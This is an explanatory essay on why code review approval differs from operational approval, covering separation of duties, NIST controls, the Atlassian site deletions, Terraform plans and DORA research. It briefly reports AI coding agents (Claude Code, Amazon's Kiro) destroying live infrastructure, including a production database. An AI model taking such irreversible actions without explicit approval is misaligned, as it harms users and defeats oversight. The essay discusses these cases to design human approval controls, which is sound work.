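# Separating code review from operational approval, and barring self-approval of high-impact actions

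## What the two approvals are, and the idea of separating duties

Code review approval and operational approval are two decisions that an organisation can make about the same software. A code review approval records a reviewer's judgement that a proposed change to code or configuration may be merged into the version of the code that the whole team shares. An operational approval permits a named actor to carry out one specified action on a specified live system within a stated time. A live system, which engineers usually call production, is one that real customers or staff depend on. A team that records only code review approval treats it as operational approval too. The main argument for keeping them apart comes from separation of duties, an old idea in bookkeeping and computer security that a task should be divided so that no party can complete it alone.

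### From proposal to execution

A change starts as a proposal, which may be a bug report, a colleague's request or an instruction typed to an AI system. The author edits a separate copy of the code, called a branch, and saves the work as commits, which are snapshots of the files. Git, the usual tool for this, computes an identifier for each commit from its contents and history, usually shortened to about the first seven characters. Changing one line changes the identifier, so a reviewer who cites it specifies an exact version of the files.

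When the work seems ready, the author opens a pull request, a page that shows how the branch differs from the shared code and proposes merging it. Colleagues then read the changes and comment on them, which is called code review. *Pull request reviews*, from the current documentation of GitHub, a widely used code hosting service, lists three decisions a reviewer can make: comment, approve or request changes. It defines approving as signalling that the changes are ready to merge, and this definition doesn't mention servers, customers or dates.

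Even the merge may not depend on that signal. A merge requires approval only if an administrator of the repository (the store that holds the code and its history) turns that requirement on. According to GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*, owners and administrators can merge a pull request that has no approving review, and a reviewer's request for changes is only informational unless a rule makes it binding.

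After the merge, the build compiles the code, runs tests and packages the result. Deployment installs that package on running machines, often first on staging, a rehearsal copy of the live system, and then on production. Some teams let a merge trigger the build and deployment automatically, so the decision to merge is also the decision to deploy, whether or not the reviewer considered deployment.

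Many consequential changes are made without a deployment. Someone runs a one-off script against the live database, changes a setting by hand, or replaces an encryption key. Such a script can sit unused in the repository for months after it is merged. When someone runs it, perhaps with a date or database name that the reviewer never saw, it takes effect in seconds.

An AI coding agent can follow most of this path on its own. The agent is a program that gives tools to a large language model, the kind of AI behind chat assistants. The model reads the instruction and some of the code, then proposes a step, such as editing a file or running a command. The program carries out the step and returns the result to the model, which proposes another, and so on until the task is complete or a person stops it. The loop that runs the tests can also run a deployment or a database query if the agent has a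 credential, meaning a password, key or token that the target system accepts.

Agents get credentials in two main ways. An agent on a developer's machine can often use whatever the developer has logged in to, and the database log then records the agent's actions under the developer's name. Alternatively, an administrator gives the agent its own account and permissions.

### Three questions about one change

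The reviewer of a pull request judges whether the change is sound. Most of the evidence is in the pull request itself: the code, the tests and the stated purpose. The judgment applies to the version the reviewer read, so GitHub lets reviewers dismiss their own approval if the pull request has since changed significantly. The pull request then needs a new review before anyone can merge it.

Operational approval is a decision about whether a particular actor may take a particular action in a given place and at a given time. Most of the evidence for that decision lies outside the code: which system the action will touch, how many records or customers it will reach, what else is happening that day, and whether a working backup exists. The requester is the person or agent that asks for an action, the approver is the party whose decision permits or refuses it, and the executor is the person, agent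 or service that carries it out. The effect is what the action will change, specified by target, values, quantity and recipients. For example, "delete these 300 rows from the orders table in the live database" states an effect, while "tidy up the orders table" is only a description.

A further question is whether the executor did what the approver permitted. Nobody can answer it before execution, because a sound script with valid permission can still run against the wrong database or run twice.

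A good answer to one question is little evidence of a good answer to the others. A script for rebuilding a database index may be correct, but running it at noon on the busiest shopping day of the year may be a terrible idea. The data's owner may also have approved a faulty script, assuming that somebody else had read it.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder that is still a standard reference on security design, draws part of this distinction in its glossary, which defines "certify" and "authorize" separately. To certify is to check that a protection mechanism is accurate, correct and complete. To authorise is to grant a principal access to certain information. A principal is the entity that receives permissions and is therefore the unit of accountability. Code review resembles certifying, although it covers all kinds of code and is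 usually far less exhaustive. Operational approval resembles authorising.

Their first illustration is also close to an operational approval. An airline might refuse its reservation agents the authority to print passenger lists, so that police requests for them reach the right level of management. The airline is concerned about who decides to print a list, even though the program that prints it may work perfectly.

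### Where the idea of separating duties comes from

Bookkeepers separated duties long before computers. The clerk who prepares a payment voucher does not also issue the cheque, because a clerk who did both could pay an invented supplier while the books still looked correct.

Saltzer and Schroeder brought a version of the idea into computing as "separation of privilege", one of their eight design principles. They credited Roger Needham with pointing out in 1973 that it was relevant to computers. They argued that a lock that needs two keys is more robust and flexible than a lock that needs one, because once it is locked, the keys can be kept apart and different programs, organisations or people made responsible for them. No single "accident, deception, or breach of trust" is then enough to compromise what the lock protects. Their examples are a bank safe-deposit box and a nuclear weapon that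 fires only if two people both give the correct command.

The guarantee holds only if no one person can obtain both keys. Otherwise, the second lock adds little more than a delay. The possible key-holders include programs, so the principle never assumed that both parties would be human. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that a user might want a file that changes only if two users agree, which ordinary file permissions could not express. This is two-party review, a rule that an action needs the agreement of two parties, neither of whom controls the other. In 1975, only a few of the most advanced systems tried to let users build such rules.

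They allowed exceptions to the principles. In their view, a design that breaks one may have a problem, so it should be checked carefully to see whether the designer has accounted for the violation. The same approach seems right for approvals, because requiring two parties for every trivial command would bring work to a halt, and some actions are safe with only one.

Twelve years later, Clark and Wilson (1987) addressed commercial security in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. They observed that most discussion of computer security concerned disclosure, meaning who may read a secret. The US Department of Defense had written criteria for computers that guard classified information. A business that runs its operations and controls its assets by computer is mainly concerned with integrity, meaning whether the data are right and whether anybody has altered them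 improperly. David Clark, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, drew their policy from existing practice in commercial data processing.

NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, on a meeting in October 1987 that followed the paper, summed up the proposal as separation of duties, well-formed transactions and an audit trail. A well-formed transaction is a procedure that changes data only in ways that keep them consistent, and people must use it instead of editing the data directly. An audit trail is a log that lets people reconstruct what happened. These parts roughly match the questions about a software change. Reviewers judge whether a script is a well-formed transaction, the separation of duties limits who may run it, and the audit trail shows whether the run matched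 what was permitted. Even excellent code review therefore cannot ensure integrity alone, because it covers only one of the three parts.

Separation of duty proved harder to turn into exact rules than to state. Nash and Poland, of the British firm Gamma Secure Systems, replied to Clark and Wilson with the example of a commercial product already widely used to protect financial transactions. It followed a well-defined and sensible policy that included separation of duty, yet it satisfied neither the Defense Department's criteria nor Clark and Wilson's own rules. They also described a real commercial policy of *dynamic* separation, in which the restriction applies to the individual item rather than the job title. A clerk may prepare some vouchers and issue cheques for others, but may never issue a cheque for a voucher that he or she prepared. Software teams need this kind of rule because the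 same engineers both write and review code. Fixed groups of "authors" and "approvers" would be clumsy for them, and it is more useful to check who did what on each change.

### The current definitions, and the dangers they address

The usual reference for current wording is *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Two of its entries are relevant here, and the minor release of August 2025 did not change the text of either.

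The first, AC-5, is "Separation of Duties". NIST asks an organisation to identify and document the duties that need separating, and then to define access permissions that support the separation. For example, staff who administer access controls should not also administer the audit functions, since they could otherwise grant themselves access and remove the traces. Because a violation can span several systems, the organisation has to consider them together. An engineer's permissions in the code repository and the deployment tool may each be harmless alone, but together let the engineer put a change into production without anyone else's approval.

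AC-3(2), "Dual Authorization", applies at the moment of action. The system must require approval from two authorised individuals before it executes any privileged command or other action that the organisation has chosen to cover. NIST suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder, and tells organisations to consider the risk of waiting for a second person when public or environmental safety needs an immediate response. Operational approval is much closer to this control than code review is. A reviewer who has never had authority over the live database is hard to count as one of the two authorised individuals, however well they know the code.

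Both entries leave the organisation to decide which duties to separate and which commands need two people, although a law or an industry standard already sets the requirement for some actions.

Separating duties guards against both honest error and abuse, but the sources give them unequal weight. Saltzer and Schroeder list accident first, ahead of deception and breach of trust. NIST explains AC-5 by the abuse of authorised privileges and "malevolent activity without collusion", and AC-3(2) by insider threats. Neither explanation mentions honest mistakes. Requiring a second person helps a good deal against a thief, who must then deceive or recruit somebody, but it does almost nothing to prevent mistakes if that person clicks "approve" without looking. An organisation that designs its approvals from the NIST text alone could easily end up requiring two people to approve an action when only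 one of them checks it.

NIST applies access enforcement to users and to "processes acting on behalf of users", which includes an AI agent working with a developer's credentials. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's definition of a principal, the developer and that agent are one unit of accountability, so neither can serve as a second party to approve the other's work. An agent with its own account raises a different problem if it has higher privileges than the developer. NIST warns that such software may indirectly give the people who invoke it more privileges than they were assigned. For example, a developer who isn't allowed to delete customer records may be able to have the agent delete them.

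### A deletion script

In this invented example, Asha asks an AI coding agent for a script that deletes customer records older than 24 months. The agent writes it, and Ben, a colleague, reviews the code and approves it at commit 4f2c9e1. Chen, who owns the customer data, is responsible for what the company keeps and deletes.

The script deletes 12,000 rows on staging. A dry run on production, which lists the rows the script would delete but doesn't delete them, returns 1.8 million.

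The second number is 150 times the first, but that alone proves nothing, because staging databases often hold only a small sample of the real data. The 1.8 million rows may all be ones that should be deleted, or they may include records the company has to keep. Reviewing the code cannot show which is true, because the same commit produced both numbers.

The pull request now shows Ben's approval beside the commit. Asha could run the script on production this afternoon if her account allows it, and the agent could too if it has a credential that the production database accepts. What does Ben's approval permit?

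## Why an approved code review does not authorise the operation

Ben's approval only permits the team to merge commit 4f2c9e1. He read the script, but he didn't choose, and wasn't asked to choose, the database it will run against, the day it will run or the person who will run it.

### What the reviewer does not see or decide

Maintenance scripts often take run-time inputs, which are values supplied by whoever starts the script. Suppose this script takes the retention period and the database address that way. Ben can check that the script handles these values properly, but not the values themselves, because nobody has typed them yet. If Asha types 4 instead of 24, the script will delete every record older than four months, even though she is running the same commit Ben reviewed, 4f2c9e1.

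Depending on the address it uses, the script deletes either staging rows, which the team can rebuild, or the real ones. The address may not appear in the command, since many scripts read it from a setting on the machine. Asha's laptop may still have the setting from her last job.

The system's live state, meaning its data and configuration, can change between the review and the run. A week after Ben approves the script, a colleague might import the customer list of a company the firm has bought, keeping the original dates. Many active customers would then have records older than 24 months. The legal team might also have told staff to preserve certain records for a court case. The same script would delete both sets of records.

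Ben can read the condition that selects the rows, but he can't work out from it how many rows it selects. If he had seen only the staging result of 12,000 rows, his estimate of the job's size would have been reasonable but badly wrong.

The size of the deletion also affects when it should happen. Deleting 1.8 million rows during the monthly billing run could slow the database for everyone else, and Ben's approval doesn't include a date.

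Code reviewers are used to changes that are easy to undo by reverting the commit. Reverting Asha's commit would remove the script from the repository but would not bring back the deleted rows. To recover them, the company would need a recent backup, somebody who has practised restoring one, and a way to put back 1.8 million records without overwriting what customers have done since.

More evidence could close most of these gaps. Asha could paste the exact command and the dry-run output into the pull request, and a careful reviewer might insist on both. But Ben would still lack the authority to accept the risk. If the script destroys records that the law requires the company to keep, Ben, however well he reviewed the code, can't have accepted that on behalf of Chen, who owns the data.

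### The Atlassian outage of April 2022

In April 2022 Atlassian, which makes the workplace tools Jira and Confluence, deleted hundreds of its customers' sites with a script that had passed peer review. Atlassian's post-incident review (2022) describes in unusual detail what the reviewers had and hadn't checked.

Atlassian calls the container for all the products a customer uses a site. The company had built the functions of an add-on called Insight into one of its main products, so it needed to delete the old standalone app wherever customers still had it. One team requested the deletion and another ran it, using an existing script. The requesting team supplied the identifiers of whole sites instead of the identifiers of the apps. The deletion API accepted either kind, deleted whatever the identifier referred to, and gave no warning.

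Peer review of the script "focused on which endpoint was being called and how". An endpoint is the address where one program accepts requests from another. The reviewers didn't check whether the identifiers referred to apps or to sites. The staging test couldn't have caught the error either, because those identifiers didn't exist in staging.

Atlassian had even tried the script on 30 live sites, where it removed the app with no side effects. However, engineers had collected the correct identifiers for those sites before the miscommunication. The trial was good evidence that the code worked, but it didn't test whether the next list of identifiers was correct.

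The next run deleted 883 sites, belonging to 775 customers, between 07:38 and 08:01 UTC on 5 April. Atlassian's monitoring raised no alarm because the deletions went through a standard workflow. A customer filed the first support ticket at 07:46, while the script was still running, but staff didn't connect the ticket with the script until 08:53.

Restoration took up to 14 days. The first customers got their sites back on 8 April and the last on 18 April. Atlassian had backups and could restore a single site, but it had never built a way to restore hundreds at once. Its first method created a new site for each deleted one, in about 70 steps, and would have taken three weeks. Engineers then devised a method that reused the old identifiers and needed a little over 30 steps. The script had also deleted customers' contact details and site addresses. Most affected customers couldn't use the support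 form because it required a valid site address. Atlassian said no customer lost more than five minutes of data.

In the company's earlier explanation, chief technology officer Sri Viswanath wrote that staff had also run the script in the wrong mode, which deleted sites permanently instead of marking them for later deletion, according to iTnews' *Atlassian blames outage on miscommunication and "faulty script"*. The mode, like the identifiers, was a run-time input.

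A separate operational approval would not necessarily have prevented this. An approver who saw 883 opaque identifiers under the heading "delete the old app" would probably have agreed, since the requesters also believed that was what the operation would do. To catch the mistake, the approver would have needed a description of the effect, generated by a program from the identifiers themselves, such as "delete 883 customer sites and everything in them".

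Atlassian's remedies mostly limited the damage a mistaken deletion can do. It immediately blocked bulk deletion of sites. It then committed to soft deletion, which keeps deleted data recoverable for a set period, and to staged rollouts with a tested rollback plan. In a progress report that November, Atlassian (2022) said it had also reduced the number of services that could carry out deletions.

### One Terraform file, several plans

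Atlassian's identifiers were outside the reviewed code. Even when a team describes its whole system in reviewed files, approving the files does not mean approving the actions that will change the system. With Terraform, a widely used tool from HashiCorp, an engineer writes a configuration that lists the servers, networks and databases that should exist, and a colleague reviews it like any other code. The file describes only the desired result, and Terraform works out later which actions will produce it.

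According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, Terraform creates a plan by first reading existing objects and updating its record of them, called the state. It then compares the configuration with the state and proposes actions to make the real objects match the configuration. A separate command, apply, carries out the actions. The plan therefore depends on the reviewed file, the state, the live system and any run-time inputs.

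HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan* uses an example with one virtual server and three resources that generate random names. When none of them exists, the plan is "4 to add, 0 to change, 0 to destroy". After the apply, the same file should produce a plan with no actions. If somebody then deleted the server by hand, the next plan would be to create a new one. Adding one option to the plan command produces a plan to destroy all four.

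The tutorial then moves one setting from the main configuration to a separate file of values. Terraform can't change that setting on the existing resource, so a new value makes it plan to destroy the resource and create a replacement. HashiCorp tells users never to commit the values file to version control. This is sensible because such files can contain secrets, but it means the pull request may not show the value that causes the destruction. The resource in the tutorial is only a random name, but the same kind of replacement could delete all the data in a database.

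Teams can give reviewers a speculative plan, a preview of the change's likely effect that nobody intends to apply. HashiCorp's hosted service starts one automatically when somebody opens a pull request. The preview is useful but can go out of date: HashiCorp's *Core Terraform Workflow Overview* warns that the plan after the merge may differ from the one on the pull request because of other merges or manual changes in the meantime. It advises the team to review the final plan and ask whether the change will disrupt service, whether any part is high risk, what to watch and whom to notify. Those are questions for an operational approval, and HashiCorp puts them after the code review.

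An engineer can also save a plan to a file, which gives an approver an exact list of changes to approve. When Terraform applies that file, it makes only those changes. HashiCorp's *Running Terraform in automation* explains how to move the saved plan from the machine that computed it to the one that will apply it. Terraform applies a saved plan immediately, so any approval has to come before someone runs the command. If there is no saved plan, Terraform computes a new one and, by default, waits for somebody to type "yes" before applying it.

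Terraform rejects a saved plan if its state record has changed since the plan was created. In kansberry's forum thread, *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, another user explains that Terraform compares two tracking fields in the plan with those in the latest state record. A manual change to the live system that doesn't alter the state record would presumably pass this check, although it may be a reason to void the approval.

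The state record itself can be wrong. *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (Grigorev, 2026) describes such a case. Alexey Grigorev runs an online course platform and had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to deploy a new website with the Terraform setup that already managed the platform. His state file was still on his old computer, so Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and started creating everything again. He stopped the apply and told the agent to remove the duplicates. Meanwhile he copied over an archive from the old computer, and the agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one. The agent then ran Terraform's destroy command, which deleted the live platform, including its database and the automated snapshots he had relied on as backups. Amazon Web Services restored the database about 24 hours later from a snapshot he couldn't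 see.

Grigorev was working alone and describes no code review, so his case doesn't show a review failing. But a reviewer who read only the configuration couldn't have predicted either result, because both depended on which state file was in the folder. Someone who read the destroy plan would have had a good chance of noticing the database in it. Grigorev now reviews every plan himself and no longer lets agents run the commands.

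### Amazon's incidents and its two reported responses

Reviewing files and plans does not stop an actor who can change the live system directly. In December 2025, an outage hit AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending. According to a Financial Times account based on unnamed sources, which Reuters relayed in February 2026, the outage lasted 13 hours and happened after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make certain changes and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

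Amazon replied publicly that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries, and called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage entirely false. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer had used a role (a set of permissions) that was broader than expected, and that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before any action. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* pointed out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that the agent had deleted the environment. Quinn (2026), a critic who advises companies on their AWS bills, complained in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* that Amazon was blaming its engineers to protect the reputation of its AI tools.

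The two accounts are compatible, because the agent may have chosen the deletion and the role may have allowed it. Amazon's explanation is the stronger argument for operational approval. If the role was the problem, a permission somebody had granted earlier for other purposes determined what could happen to a live system that day. Amazon's statement doesn't mention a second person who decided on the deletion.

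Amazon also announced new safeguards, including "mandatory peer review for production access". This is an operational control because it applies to the ability to act on the live system, whether or not anyone has written code. Its strength depends on details that Amazon's statement leaves out. A peer who approves one specified deletion gives operational approval, but approving a month's access to production mostly repeats the arrangement that failed.

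The other reported response, which would be a code review control, followed trouble at Amazon's retail site in March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites the Financial Times for four high-severity incidents in one week, including six hours in which shoppers couldn't check out. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, also drawing on the Financial Times, reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's sign-off on all AI-assisted code changes.

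Amazon said reports of new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools were false, and told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers don't need senior sign-off on AI-assisted changes. It also denied that AI-written code had caused any of the incidents. It said only one incident involved an AI tool, and that in that case an engineer followed bad advice the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

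Other reports suggest that Amazon did tighten its procedures. Roytburg cites internal documents, obtained by CNBC, in which a senior vice president promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. NDTV, citing Business Insider, described a 90-day programme requiring engineers to get two reviews and document their changes before deploying them to about 335 critical systems. That rule applies to everyone who works on those systems, so it may not be the one Amazon denied, which concerned engineers using AI tools.

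The sign-off rule, if it existed, would probably have done little to prevent the incidents as Amazon describes them. In December the failure was in the permissions, and a senior engineer reviewing code would have had no particular reason to check them. In March the engineer acted on bad advice, and there was no AI-written code to sign off. Peer review of the specific production action might have stopped either incident, provided the peer had better information than the tool.

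### When the merge is the release decision

Many competent teams reject the separation for ordinary software changes. They practise continuous deployment, which automatically deploys every merged change that passes its tests. For them, the merge is meant to be the release decision, and a second approval would make things worse.

There is a good case against requiring a separate approval after code review. The author and the reviewer understand a change best on the day they discuss it, and a later approver usually knows less. When a small change goes live within minutes of the merge, the system has little time to drift, and the cause of any failure is easy to find. Extra approvals make changes queue up and go out in large batches, which are harder to diagnose. DORA, a research programme on software delivery, has linked external approval boards with slower delivery.

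Teams apply the same approach to infrastructure. Spacelift, which sells automation for Terraform, says a common tactic is for reviewers to read the plan on the pull request and for the merge to trigger the apply. HashiCorp's workflow guide describes a team that notices a likely disruption in the plan and delays the merge until a maintenance window. Those reviewers are deciding when to apply the change, so their approval does cover more than the soundness of the code.

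Code review can serve as operational approval if the pull request fixes all the inputs, including the target, the values and any list of identifiers, so that the operator has nothing to type afterwards. With Terraform, an apply that starts after the merge normally computes a new plan, which may differ from the one the reviewers approved. The team can set the pipeline to stop if the plans differ.

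A staged rollout makes up for much of what reviewers can't know about the live system. The pipeline sends the change to a small share of servers or customers and continues only if nothing goes wrong. Each stage has to use the same inputs as the full run. Atlassian's trial on 30 sites didn't meet this requirement, because the full run used a list from a different source.

The team also needs a tested automatic rollback. This is realistic for most application code because the pipeline can reinstall the previous version. Reinstalling code does not restore deleted records, recall sent emails or reverse completed payments. Atlassian's backups were sound, and its customers still waited up to two weeks because nobody had rehearsed a restoration on that scale.

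Finally, reviewers have to know that they are authorising a release, and they need the authority to do so. GitHub defines approval only as readiness to merge, so a team that also treats it as permission to release has to tell its reviewers. A reviewer who assumes someone else will check the change before it goes live may well approve things they would otherwise question.

If all of this is in place, one recorded decision can serve as both approvals, and a second approval would only add delay. Asha's script falls far short of this standard, but her team could fix that. She could commit the cutoff date and the database name, and attach the dry-run result of 1.8 million rows. The script could move rows in small batches to a holding table, and somebody could practise restoring them from it before the real run. The repository could require Chen's approval as well as Ben's, with a note that merging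 starts the deletion. Chen's approval of that pull request would then authorise the run that follows the merge. Running the script again in the spring with a new cutoff date would need a new decision from Chen.

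## Choosing which actions need a separate approval

Asha needs Chen's permission for the deletion, but most of her team's daily work doesn't need anyone's permission. If every test run and server restart had to wait for Chen, the data's owner, work would stop or Chen would start approving requests without reading them. An organisation therefore has to decide in advance which actions need a separate operational approval. It can't leave the choice to the requester, because people in a hurry tend to think their own request is routine.

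The candidates for separate approval are elevated actions, which need more than everyday permissions or whose harm would be large or hard to undo. That definition is too loose to apply to a queue of requests, so it needs to be made into a rule.

### Four questions and four classes

The rule should sort actions by their effect. The name of a command is a poor guide, because the same delete command can remove a temporary file or the only backup. Authorship isn't much better, because it doesn't show what a change does to the live system. The Decoder reported that Amazon required sign-off for AI-assisted changes, which would have been a rule of this kind, but Amazon denied it. Amazon's 90-day programme instead covered changes to about 335 systems that directly affect customers. That is closer to sorting by effect, although a spelling correction and a mass deletion on the same system would both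 need two reviewers.

Whether an action needs a separate approval depends first on whether anyone can undo its effect, and how long that would take. An undo procedure counts only if somebody has tried it at the scale of the action. Atlassian knew how to restore one site, but still needed up to two weeks to restore 883. Some effects can't be undone, such as sending an email or leaking a file.

The next step is to count the people or systems the action can reach before someone could stop it. For a staged release, this includes only those in the first stage, provided the release actually halts if that stage goes wrong.

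Privilege matters partly because elevated permissions usually allow much more than the task requires. Some actions also change what people can do later, by granting permissions, switching off a log or altering the approval rules. The risk of such an action includes everything it later allows, even if the immediate change is only one line in a settings file.

The remaining question is whether the action puts money, personal data or anyone's physical safety at risk. Whoever answers it should assume a plausible mistake, such as typing 4 instead of 24, because an action that goes to plan rarely hurts anybody.

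The worst answer should settle the class. Averaging the answers would be a mistake, since deleting the only backup touches one system and moves no money, and would come out looking moderate. An organisation can instead work down this list and stop at the first entry that fits:

1. *Two approvers.* Nobody can undo the effect, and it puts at risk safety, a large sum or many people's data. Or the action weakens a safeguard that other decisions rely on, such as backups, logs or the approval rules.
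2. *One independent approver.* Undoing the effect would be impossible, slow or untried; or the action reaches more than a set number of people, needs elevated permissions, or puts at risk safety, personal data or more than a set sum.
3. *Run and notify.* The action changes a live or shared system. The executor goes ahead, and the system's owner gets a message with the change and the way to undo it.
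4. *Run freely.* Everything else.

Each organisation has to set its own limits. Suppose a company requires one approver for any action that affects more than 1,000 people or involves more than £10,000, and treats £100,000 as a large sum. Ten actions would then be classified as follows.

| Action | Class | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests on a developer's own branch | Run freely | Nobody else uses the branch |
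| Count yesterday's errors on the live system with a read-only account | Run freely | Changes nothing and reveals no personal data |
| Restart one of twenty identical web servers | Run and notify | Live system, but the other nineteen carry the load |
| Release a reviewed change to the search page in stages, with a tested automatic rollback | Run and notify | The first stage reaches few people and the pipeline can undo it |
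| Email a service notice to 400,000 customers | One approver | Nobody can recall it, but it contains nothing sensitive |
| Grant an engineer write access to the live customer database for two hours | One approver | Elevated permission over personal data |
| Delete 1.8 million expired records after copying them to a holding table and practising the restore | One approver | Many people's data, but recoverable |
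| Pay £250,000 to a new supplier | Two approvers | Large sum that the company may never recover |
| Delete the last month's backups of the live database | Two approvers | Removes the means of undoing later mistakes |
| Change the approval rules so that bulk deletions need no approver | Two approvers | Affects every later deletion |

Asha's deletion would need two approvers without the holding table. Engineers can often move an action to a lower class by making it safer, which may take less work than finding another approver for every run. Permission grants also fall into different classes. The two-hour grant needs one approver because it expires and covers only one database. A grant that lets someone give permissions to others belongs in the same class as changes to the approval rules, because its holder can bypass those rules.

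A program deletes old backups every night without anyone approving each deletion, so the approval applies to the schedule instead. Shortening retention from 90 days to 7 removes backups just as deleting them by hand would, so that change needs two approvers.

A program, rather than the requester, should classify each action based on its effect. An action that no rule covers should go to one approver until somebody has classified it.

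### The tiers in AWS's guidance for agents

AWS, Amazon's cloud division, recommends a similar scheme for AI agents in *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*. Agents take low-risk, reversible actions on their own, medium-risk actions with an operator's knowledge, and high-risk or irreversible actions only with explicit human approval. AWS advises teams to write these tiers as policies and enforce them through a gateway, a program between the agent and its tools, before the agent can act.

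AWS sorts actions by impact and reversibility and doesn't list privilege separately. Granting access that someone could revoke in a minute might therefore look low-risk and reversible, even though the recipient could copy a database in that minute. Asking about privilege catches this case. This scheme also has no tier that requires two approvers.

A companion page, AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows*, comes closer to one. It covers changes to the agents themselves. Minor rewording of an agent's instructions needs only automated checks, and a new tool integration also needs peer review. The highest tier requires automated checks and approval from several people, including a technical lead and a business owner. It applies to giving the agent more autonomy, adding a new category of tool, replacing its model or altering its guardrails (the restrictions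 on what it may do). AWS puts changes to an agent's limits in this tier for much the same reason that changes to approval rules need two approvers.

The lowest tier is harder to apply than it looks. AWS reserves it for edits that can't materially alter the agent's behaviour, and with a language model, somebody has to judge whether changing a sentence could do that. The automated checks help only with the behaviour they test.

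Both pages tell teams to plan for an approver who doesn't answer. For an agent's action, AWS suggests passing the request to another reviewer or falling back to a safe default. For low-risk changes to agents, it also allows automatic approval after a timeout. A change that can go ahead without an answer probably belongs in "run and notify", where nobody will later mistake the timeout for a decision. If nobody answers a request for an elevated action, the request has to be denied.

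### How many requests people can read

A team can check whether its classes are realistic before it introduces them. Suppose engineers and agents make 600 requests a day, and a person needs 4 minutes to read each one. Reading them all would take 40 hours a day, or five people working eight hours each. If only one person is assigned, with four hours a day available, each request gets 24 seconds.

If the rule selects 12 of the 600 requests and the approver spends 20 minutes on each, the work takes 4 hours. That gives the approver time to open the dry-run output, look up the target and ask the requester a question. The other 588 requests depend on automated checks, notification and the ability to undo the actions, so skipping separate approval for them is safe only if those safeguards work.

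Small changes to the rule quickly use up the available time. If three of the twelve requests need two approvers, the 15 readings take 5 hours instead of 4. If a cautious manager widens the rule to cover 60 requests, the 4 hours allow only 4 minutes for each, and the approver goes back to skimming them.

Daily totals also don't show how long requests wait. If eight of the twelve arrive together on a Friday afternoon and only one person is reading them, the last waits two hours and twenty minutes to be opened. AWS recommends monitoring queue length for this reason.

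Twenty minutes is an assumption, and some requests will need an hour. Whatever the time per request, attention is limited and declines with use. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), the security rules for businesses that handle payment cards, calls code review tiring and recommends reviewing small amounts at a time and monitoring reviewers' workload. Operational approvals probably tire people in a similar way, and frequent prompts can turn approval into a habit.

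### The DORA research on change approval

Software delivery research by DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment) gives another reason to keep the approver classes small. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, an unrelated law for the financial sector, is also shortened to DORA. From here on, "DORA" means the researchers and "the Resilience Act" means the law.

DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* draws on that year's survey of almost 1,000 people. About 30% worked in development or engineering, 26% in DevOps or site reliability, and 16% were managers. Half were in North America. They were asked how often their organisation deployed the main application they worked on, how long committed code took to reach production, how quickly staff restored service after a failure, and what percentage of changes degraded the service and needed a fix (the change fail rate). Their answers are self-reported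 rather than taken from deployment logs.

The analysis linked worse speed and stability with heavyweight approval, such as a change approval board, where a group outside the team decides whether changes may go ahead. Organisations where people clearly understood the approval process did better on both speed and stability. In its advice on change approval, DORA adds that it found no evidence linking more formal, external review with a lower change fail rate. DORA's hypothesis, which it says its data supported, is that slow approvals make teams release larger batches less often, and that large batches fail more.

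DORA writes that such processes "negatively impact" performance, which is a causal claim, but a survey at one point in time can show only that two things occur together in the organisations surveyed. The finding is still useful because, if boards prevented a large share of failures, one would expect organisations with boards to report fewer of them, and they didn't.

The survey can't show what would happen if a company abolished its approval board. The failures may have come first, and DORA observes that organisations often respond to instability by adding approvals. The failures and the board may also have a common cause. Companies with more than 5,000 employees performed worse in the survey, which DORA attributed to heavyweight processes and to tightly coupled systems, where a change to one part easily breaks another. Old, tangled software could cause frequent failures and also lead a company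 to set up an approval board. The report's stated 3% margin of error doesn't account for either problem.

Change fail rate is also a weak measure of rare disasters. A ten-minute slowdown and the loss of 883 customer sites each count as one failed change. In the 2019 results, the elite, high and medium performers all had medians in the 0 to 15% band, while the low performers' median was in the 46 to 60% band. An approval that stopped one catastrophic deletion in five years would hardly affect these figures. The survey is fair evidence against sending every code deployment to an outside board, but it provides very little evidence about whether Chen should approve a deletion.

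DORA's advice leaves room for separate approvals. DORA recommends peer review when code enters the shared repository, backed by automated tests and monitoring. It also calls treating all changes alike a common mistake, and advises teams to flag high-risk changes early for additional scrutiny. It would keep change advisory boards to coordinate between teams and make business decisions that weigh speed against risk.

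According to DORA, separation of duties also doesn't require an approval board. The usual requirement is that someone other than the author approves the change, so that no individual controls the whole process, and a colleague's recorded review meets it. This works well for routine changes, provided that the pull request fixes the inputs and the author can't reach production by another route.

### Where law and standards leave no choice

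Some rules use stricter wording than DORA's summary, and an organisation under them can't choose its classes freely.

Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774 sets out the Resilience Act's detailed technical rules for banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU. Article 17(1)(b) requires "mechanisms to ensure the independence of the functions that approve changes" from the functions responsible for requesting and implementing them. It applies to all changes to software, hardware, firmware, systems or security parameters, with no exemption for small ones. Firms must also identify a fall-back procedure for each change, and document, reassess and approve emergency changes after making them.

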